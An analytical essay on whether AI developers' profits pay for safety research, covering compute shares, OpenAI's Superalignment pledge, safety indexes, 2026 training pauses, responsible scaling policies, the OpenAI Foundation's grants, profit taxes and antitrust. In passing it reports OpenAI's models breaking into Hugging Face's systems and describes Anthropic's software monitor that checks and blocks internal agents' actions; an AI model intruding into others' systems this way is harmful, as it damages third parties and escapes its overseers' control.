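Higher profits can do less for safety when a premise of the argument is only partly true. Suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion and spends 6 percent of it, or $60 million, on safety. If customers would have paid for half of that work anyway, only $30 million is additional. If rivals can use only half of what researchers learn from the additional work, $15 million has paid for knowledge that spreads to them.

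### Money, compute and time

Developers have the money for safety research, though so far little of it comes from rents. Anthropic's margin mostly repays past spending, but investors hoping for rents have supplied a great deal of capital. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as thezvi notes. It needs much of this for its compute commitments, but a $500 million safety research programme would take less than half a percent of the total. Google and Meta could pay for one out of their advertising profits.

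Compute and researchers are scarcer than money. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for both, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) discloses the share of its compute that goes to safety. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that during one sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute, and 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI itself.

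These percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety work used about $360 million of compute in six months, or 4 percent of the whole bill and 2 percent of revenue. This estimate is crude because the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude and nobody outside the company can check the sample week. The true figure could well be higher. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Anthropic classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, and that the company said some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips.

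If Anthropic doubled the share of its compute used for safety from 6 to 12 percent, the share left for capability research would fall from 94 to 88 percent. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, Anthropic would reach each later stage of capability about 17 days late. With a safety share of 30 percent, the delay would be about two and a half months. These estimates probably overstate the delay, because they assume that only compute drives progress and that safety work contributes nothing to capability.

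A seventeen-day delay is small in a market where open models trail the leaders by four to six months. A delay of two and a half months is large, because a rival can overtake a leading model in about three. A leading developer can therefore afford a much larger safety budget than Anthropic's, up to a point, but it could lose its lead during a long halt. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

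The third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a developer loses by falling behind. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models were weak relative to OpenAI's during those months, and its growth slowed, though seasonal demand may have contributed. Revenue still rose by nearly half over the quarter. Anthropic fell somewhat behind for a few months without driving its customers away, which mildly supports the view that developers have room to be careful.

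### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team of about 25 people after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who all said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not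 respond to Kahn's questions.

Nobody had defined the promise precisely. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had "to date", and the company was growing fast. If OpenAI had given the team 5 percent of its July 2023 compute each year while its total compute tripled annually, it could have kept the promise even as the team's share of the total fell from 5 percent in the first year to 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

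The reason the team never received the chips is less certain. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. In either case, OpenAI had chips and used them for other purposes. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) repeated this complaint that August when it listed further departures, including that of the cofounder John Schulman.

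Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would focus more on rigorously testing the models it was developing and less on theories about controlling future ones. Some of the effort may have moved to other teams. But testing a model before its sale is safety work that customers partly pay for, whereas the disbanded team worked on a danger that no customer had yet encountered. OpenAI's case is poor evidence for the premise that developers choose to spend on safety when investors expect them to become rich.

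### Counting people and papers

Safety staff also appear to be a small share of employees. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared investment in safety staff to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 worked at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI.

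The companies define safety staff differently, so the total combines inconsistent counts. It also leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on safety. The denominator includes salespeople and lawyers, who don't work on models. If only a third of the 11,000 employees do, safety staff make up about 10 percent of that group. The count is still good enough to show that these companies employ hundreds of people in safety roles rather than thousands, and that xAI employs hardly any.

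Publications are easier to count than spending, but harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers concerned safety. It then used a statistical model to estimate how the safety share changed over time at each company. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, whose posts date from 2021 to 2025.

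The share of a company's posts that are about safety can fall even as the number of safety posts rises. A company that publishes 10 safety posts out of 12 in one year and 15 out of 30 in the next goes from 83 to 50 percent. The analysis itself offers a similar explanation for Anthropic, whose product teams have become more vocal. It still concludes that Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly dates from 2023, but 86 titles are not enough evidence for that. It also counts every item equally, although DeepMind lists its papers in an index while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs.

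Safety research has grown outside the companies, which suggests that it may not depend on their profits. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and the border between safety and neighbouring topics such as factual accuracy is fuzzy. DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, which is at most a tenth of the total. Most of this research would exist if the three developers had earned nothing. However, the conference count leaves out much of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish on their own sites, as well as work that needs access to unreleased models, which only the developers can do or permit.

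### Do richer companies do more?

If profits paid for safety, the companies with the richest owners should do the most safety work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June. The highest grade, an A+, is worth 4.3 points. The table compares the results for the five American developers with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

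| Developer | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Investors and fast-growing sales |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Investors and fast-growing sales |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Google's advertising and cloud profits |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Meta's advertising profits |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026 |

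Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers without a rich parent company, scored highest of the nine on safety practices. Google came third, Meta fourth and xAI seventh. Alphabet and Meta have had large, dependable profits for years, but on these scores those profits have not led to better safety practices than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on outside funding.

DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which have far less capital than the American leaders, also did badly, coming last with scores of 0.47 and 0.33. Safety work may require some minimum of money, but above that level the differences between companies seem to come from something other than money. Anthropic's founders made safety part of the company's stated purpose, and people who join for that reason also push it toward safety.

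The Index is an imperfect measure of spending because the experts graded what companies do and disclose, so a developer that spent heavily in private would get little credit. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's survey. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so small changes between the years mean little. The publication data partly favour Google, since DeepMind appears on more safety papers at the conferences than either rival. But DeepMind also publishes a great deal of other work there, and its safety researchers have reported difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, according to the January analysis of blog posts and papers.

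Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its score rose by 0.02. Its safety spending may still have grown a lot. Tom's Hardware puts its compute for training, research and internal use at $1.20 billion or more in the first period and $5.93 billion or more in the second. If safety's share stayed at 6 percent, spending on safety compute rose from about $70 million to $360 million. Nobody has published the 2025 share, so this is only an illustration.

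A defender of large profits can say that, after that increase, Anthropic does five times as much safety research, and that the knowledge gained lasts. A critic can say that capability research also grew fivefold, so safety knowledge had no more time to catch up. Gan's model largely supports the critic, because in it the danger falls when safety gets a higher share or the pace slows.

It is also unclear how much of the spending depends on rents. Anthropic runs about 30,000 AI agents at a time on its main internal research platform, and software checks each action before the agents take it. In August 2026 the software blocked about one decision in 47,000, and human reviewers received about 50 serious cases a week. Agents that corrupted Anthropic's code would hurt Anthropic first, so the company would surely pay for some such system even without rents. Research on models that might deceive their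 developers years from now is more likely to depend on rents, but the disclosed 6 percent does not separate the two kinds of spending.

### The training pauses of 2026

A developer that stops training gives up time, which the calculation above suggests is dearer than research money. Several developers did so in 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup whose site hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later announced a two-week training pause and tighter security controls (Kahn, August 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. Earlier in the year, it had also held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered the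 company to suspend Fable 5 within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute, so part of that delay was not Anthropic's choice.

A training pause may cost a developer little at first. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, and it keeps most of what they pay. A developer in that position could use its idle training chips to serve more customers and would probably earn more in the month it paused, if the chips suited the work. The loss comes later, when rivals release better models. A developer's ability to pause therefore depends more on a secure competitive position than on cash.

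Incidents explain the timing best. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, and that Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". OpenAI was losing money by outside estimates, so it had no profits to spend on safety. It is also unclear whether the pause went beyond OpenAI's own interest, since a company whose software breaks into other businesses can expect lawsuits and investigations.

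Competition explains why the pauses were short. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 days later, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, and thezvi thinks its prospectus played down how much it would pay for safety to appeal to investors. A company has reason to understate this when selling shares and to overstate it when addressing the public, so neither account is reliable.

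Employees may also influence safety decisions. Over a thousand people at frontier developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers whom rivals would gladly hire can threaten to leave, which gives them a share of the industry's scarcity rent and lets them demand caution as well as pay. How much employees influenced either company's decisions is unknown.

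### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company could not be sure of keeping it safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment and added an appendix on competitors. According to Mentat, Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders judged both that the company was leading the race and that the danger had become material.

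Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

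In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi recounts that some outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. But the company had always been able to revise the policy, and it did not abandon safety work. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and added regular reports on the risks of its models. Several demanding measures, including a high standard of protection against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also published a list of nonbinding safety goals. By April it had launched the ambitious research projects on that list, which suggests that a company can keep paying for research after it stops promising to wait.

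Profit explains the change poorly. Anthropic was growing richer very quickly when it made the change, and if expected rents made companies more patient, its promise should have become easier to keep. The company's own explanation, competition, fits better. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting replacement.

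The new policy gives some support to defenders of large profits, because it makes caution depend on a lead, and a lead produces an innovation rent. If Anthropic were a year ahead, the policy would allow it to use the time for safety. But at most one developer can lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, all the others would be free to race, and the leader's margin would shrink while it waited. Each would also have a reason to hurry until it took the lead, when its promise to be careful would apply. Because Anthropic judges for itself whether it leads, outsiders cannot easily tell when the condition has been met.

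METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has criticized the company's judgment of danger. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI might greatly speed up AI research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate a lot before AI fully automated it.

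After a later investigation inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the danger half of the condition may soon matter, and Anthropic's leaders will have to decide whether they are far enough ahead to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix on competitors.

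### Who else gets the results

Some developers share a good deal of their safety work. The Index's experts gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, among the best grades any of the three received in any category. Meta and the others got D+ or lower.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He proposed it as a common measure of progress for shared safety standards, and conceded that the disclosure would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the disclosure but notes that it covers only the first stage of training, and that differences in how companies split text into tokens make comparisons hard. This is reasonable evidence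 that a developer will sometimes give up an advantage to help the whole industry, though OpenAI is campaigning for common limits on speed and also gains if its measure becomes the standard.

Anthropic withheld more, removing from METR's published investigation the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Some of that information would help rivals build models faster, so a developer can have both a good safety reason and a commercial reason to keep it secret. Outsiders can see only that something was removed.

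Precautions can spread between companies more easily than research does. In its February policy, Anthropic also committed to matching a competitor's protections if they work better than its own and it can adopt them at similar cost. A safeguard that one developer pays to invent could therefore protect another's users. Because of the cost condition, cheap precautions will spread this way first, and those that slow a company down may not spread at all.

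## Turning AI profits into money for public safety research

When a developer pays for safety research, it also decides what to study and how much to publish. Outside researchers can ask questions that developers would rather avoid, but they need salaries and compute. AI profits can reach them through gifts, promises and taxes. These channels differ in how much money they can provide, how soon and how certainly it arrives, and how much influence the payer has over the research.

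### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with businesses, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. But it needed more money for compute than donors would give. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

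OpenAI's profit cap worked like a 100 percent tax on profits above a threshold, so the nonprofit would collect nothing unless the company became extraordinarily profitable. Meanwhile, the work moved to the subsidiary, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*.

By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made part of its funding conditional on a new structure. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI removed the caps on investor returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation will also get more shares if the company's value reaches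 a set milestone.

An invented example shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose the caps would have limited investors to $100 billion in total. The table shows the nonprofit's share, in billions of dollars, of the money owners eventually receive.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 200 | 100 | 52 |
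| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

If the total is either $100 billion or $1 trillion, the cap is worth more to the Foundation on average than the smaller share it accepted, as long as the chance of $1 trillion is above about 4 percent. The Foundation therefore gave up most of a possible windfall for a smaller share that it is more likely to collect. Whether it got a fair price depends on the real caps, most of which OpenAI never published, and on whether investors would have kept funding a company that capped their returns.

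### What the Foundation has given away

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax return for 2025. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million. By 31 December it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of its year-end holdings.

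That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the stake for only two months and cannot easily spend shares in an unlisted company. But US law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion for the Foundation. The rule does not apply to it because it does not file as a private foundation.

Almost none of the $41 million can have gone to safety research. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. If the return counts those awards in full, at most about $1 million was left for everything else.

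The nonprofit gave more to safety when it had far fewer assets. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants and $14.7 million in assets. Observer identified two safety grants among them: $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. Together they were about a quarter of the year's giving. The nonprofit also described other support for safety research on the form, so the share may be higher.

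The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities on its tax filings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The 2024 return partly supports this. Its one-sentence mission statement doesn't mention safety, but its longer account of the year's work includes safety grants, new safety research and a committee that oversees the release of models. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that these forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI pursues its charitable purpose. He thinks that whether its products serve humanity matters as much as its grants.

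The Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. In October 2025 it had promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for helping society withstand the risks of AI. In March 2026 Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year, some of which counts towards the $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At $1 billion a year, paying out the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

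The Foundation has announced these programmes, among others, in 2026:

| Programme | Amount, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Jobs and economic security | 250 |
| AI resilience | over 130 |
| Public data for health research | over 125 |
| First life sciences grants, including Alzheimer's disease | 100 |
| Community organisations | 50 |

Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, call the $250 million an initial commitment that covers the OpenAI Foundation's own work as well as grants. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that some valuable datasets never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The same is true of much safety research. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists the 163 groups that received the community money, including legal aid offices, arts organisations and local newsrooms.

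Safety research in the narrow sense is one part of the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides the programme into defence against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety, which covers independent testing and alignment research. He does not say how much money each part gets. An equal split would put about $33 million into model safety, roughly 3 percent of the approved $1 billion. Even if the whole programme went to model safety, the share would be 13 percent. Some of the money without a public label may also pay for safety, and work on pandemics and computer security can prevent harm from AI, so the total depends on what counts as safety spending.

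The Foundation could give far more, but its wealth is a claim on the future profits of a company that lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

### Pledges at Anthropic and an older fortune

Anthropic's wealth reaches charities through its founders and employees. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include a $2 billion charge for this matching. If the founders together owned 10 percent of a $2 trillion company, their pledge would be worth $160 billion, about as much as the OpenAI Foundation's holdings.

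The founders have pledged to give but have not said how much will go to safety, and they could choose global health or another cause instead. Employees can make a gift irrevocable by moving shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants, but US law sets no deadline for such a fund to spend the money. The public listing helps donors give sooner because they can now begin to turn their shares into cash.

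Because hundreds of employees decide separately which projects to fund, no single board can veto an awkward one. But they work for the same company, tend to know the same researchers, and often still hold shares after donating some.

A technology fortune can take about a decade to reach safety research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Facebook started in 2004, and the funder began making sizeable AI safety grants about a decade later. It has since spent tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety and has probably been the largest private funder of outside researchers. The money arrived before the AI companies had profits to give, and it has paid for work that no customer would buy, though a critic of platforms might call part of Facebook's profit extractive.

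Open Philanthropy's income doesn't depend on any one AI developer's success, but it has had ties to two. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funds so much of the small field of AI safety that researchers whose ideas it rejects have few other places to seek funding.

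Developers also support outsiders directly, on a much smaller scale. Several paid into the AI Safety Fund, which had a little over $10 million and chose its later grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, which used to run the fund, has since closed. In September 2026, OpenAI started a fellowship that gives outside researchers a stipend, compute and mentors from its staff for about five months. Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Credits cost a developer less than their face value if it has chips to spare, and they only help with research that suits its product.

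### Taxing a rent without stopping the work

A government could require AI companies to help fund public safety research. Ricardo argued that a tax on the rent of land falls entirely on landlords, because the land stays where it is and the price of grain doesn't change. A tax on quasi-rent, the income that repays an earlier investment, wouldn't stop developers from running their existing models, but it would discourage them from training new ones.

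The earlier example of a $2 billion training run with a two-in-three chance of success shows the difference. The developer only breaks even on average if success brings a surplus of $3 billion, and earns a monopoly rent if an exclusive contract raises the surplus to $4 billion. The table shows the developer's expected gain, in billions of dollars, under three kinds of 50 percent tax.

| Tax | Surplus of 3 | Surplus of 4 |
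|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.67 |
| Half of all income above running costs | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Half of the profit on successful models | −0.33 | 0 |
| Half of the profit, with a refund of half the loss on failures | 0 | 0.33 |

A tax on all income above running costs stops both projects. A tax on successful models alone stops the project that only breaks even, because the government takes half of the gains and bears none of the losses. With refunds, the government pays half of the cost and collects half of the income. This halves the developer's expected gain but never makes it negative, so any project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing. On average, the government collects nothing from the project that only breaks even and $0.33 billion from the one that earns a rent.

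Norway taxes oil companies in roughly this way. It takes 78 percent of their profits, lets them deduct most investment at once, and refunds much of the tax value of losses. Companies have kept drilling there. But Norway's oil cannot move, while an AI developer can shift profits, patents or even its headquarters to another country.

A tax with refunds would also cost the government money at first. Anthropic's operations have so far lost money, so it would receive payments. Nvidia earns the clearest rent today, and if its profit continued at the current rate, a 1 percent levy on it would raise about $2.6 billion a year, about five times the $500 million research programme in the earlier example. The levy might slow Nvidia's competitors a little, since they hope for similar profits. None of this money would go to safety research unless legislators voted to spend it that way.

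Tax design could also affect how fast developers race. In Gan's model, they hurry because the leader's prize is large relative to what every surviving developer keeps. A tax that takes the same fraction of both leaves the race unchanged. A steeply progressive tax that takes two thirds of the leader's prize and none of what every surviving developer keeps would slow it, and in Gan's main scenario would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, even with no spending on safety. But the same tax would make investors less willing to fund a company that hopes to lead, which the model doesn't account for.

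### A promise made before the profits

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed in 2020, would be a binding contract committing a company in advance to share its profits if they ever became enormous. Payments would depend on the company's profit as a share of world economic output. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

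With world output at about $120 trillion, a company would start paying when its annual profit reached $120 billion. A company that earned $260 billion, as Nvidia does now and as Anthropic must eventually do to justify its share price, would pay only $1.4 billion. One that earned $2.4 trillion, which no company has ever done, would pay about $250 billion.

Promising to give away part of any huge future profits costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, which is the main reason to ask early. But the money arrives only after a company has made those profits, and research on controlling advanced AI is most valuable before anyone builds it. The proposal was also meant to spread the benefits of AI widely, with safety research as one possible use among many. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, a broadly similar promise, is a discouraging precedent because the company replaced it after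 six years, before investors had reached it. A contract that outsiders can enforce would be harder to undo, but no frontier developer is known to have signed one.

### Public wealth funds and public laboratories

A public wealth fund invests money for a country's citizens and spends part of the return. Norway's fund holds the country's oil income, and the government can spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. A fund that owned AI shares could pay for research the same way. Buying the shares at market price would not discourage investment, but the fund would earn only an ordinary return unless AI companies did better than investors expected. Requiring each new developer to give the government free shares would act like a tax on investment, because investors would bear the whole cost and keep only part of the income.

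Safety research would also have to compete with other uses of a wealth fund's money. Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend, and they would probably object if the state cut it to pay for alignment research. And a government that owned a large share of a developer would lose money whenever its regulators slowed that developer down.

Direct public funding avoids both problems and does not depend on AI companies earning rents. The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and has since given it a budget of about £66 million a year from ordinary taxation. The institute's staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and it makes grants to outside researchers. Arrow's argument that bodies that don't seek profit should pay for invention applies strongly here, because this research mostly benefits the public.

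Governments can fund research quickly once ministers decide to, but their priorities change. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It also relies on developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. Its Alignment Project combines public and private money, including about $7.5 million that OpenAI contributed in early 2026. The institute selects the projects, so a company can pay for research without choosing who does it.

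### When the funder owns the developer

The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is almost entirely OpenAI shares. Suppose the Foundation funds a study that finds a serious flaw, OpenAI delays a model for three months, and its shares fall 2 percent. The Foundation would lose $3.3 billion, about 25 times its announced resilience grants, and have that much less for Alzheimer's research and its other work. A foundation that owned shares in all the developers would lose less, because some of OpenAI's customers would move to other companies in its portfolio.

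The directors could influence research without suppressing any of it, by preferring topics that cannot slow OpenAI down. Better pandemic detection, for instance, makes it safer to release capable models, while research on when to halt training could stop a release. Most of the Foundation's announced programmes carry little risk for the company. This doesn't prove anything about the directors' motives, because work on diseases and pandemics is worth funding anyway, and the programmes also include research on how chatbots affect young people, which could embarrass OpenAI.

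The Foundation and the company also have people in common. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman, the company's chief executive, is a director of the Foundation. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, cofounded OpenAI. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, and critics worry even more about the Foundation's governance than its size, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. However, in September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is a prominent alignment researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work before leaving the company in 2021.

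The simplest remedy is for the OpenAI Foundation to sell shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints the company's directors through special voting rights, so it could presumably sell most of its stake and still control the board. Selling a tenth of its holdings each year would bring in about $17 billion at the 2025 valuation. It would be hard to sell that much before OpenAI goes public, and a large sale would lower the share price.

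Selling some of the OpenAI shares early looks better than keeping them all. A reasonable argument for keeping them is that they will be worth most if OpenAI's models become very powerful very quickly, which is when the world will most need safety research. But this strategy, which philanthropists call mission hedging, works badly for AI safety because the research takes years and has to start before the shares have risen. The shares would also collapse after a disaster, when money for repairs would be most useful.

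A separate board could also choose the safety grants. For that board to be meaningfully independent, the Foundation would have to give it a fixed sum that it could not take back, and no one from the company could sit on it. Long grants would also help, because researchers who hope to renew a grant may soften their conclusions without being asked. The Foundation could do this with $5 billion, a fifth of its existing pledge, and still control OpenAI.

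Money alone doesn't make outside researchers independent, because they also depend on developers for access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its safety work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased models, source code and training data where an assessment requires it. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to speak with staff and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.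 OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Government-funded researchers would face the same restrictions unless the law gave them a right of access.

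## Antitrust law, agreements to slow down, and safety rules that shut out rivals

Outside researchers can discover a danger, but they cannot make developers wait for a fix. Developers could agree to wait, and in Gan's model a limit that binds all of them works far better than one company's restraint. But when rivals agree to hold back new products, competition authorities usually suspect a cartel. A government could impose the limit by law instead, though the leading companies might then help write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

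### How a slowdown differs from price fixing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

If four developers agree to raise the price of a subscription from $20 to $25 a month, customers lose $5 a month and get nothing for it. If the four instead keep the price at $20 but agree to release their next models six months late, customers wait longer for something better. That loss is harder to measure, and customers gain if the extra testing prevents accidents. A court might still class the second agreement as a limit on output. If it did, a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement,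 according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm adds that developers would look much better in court if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

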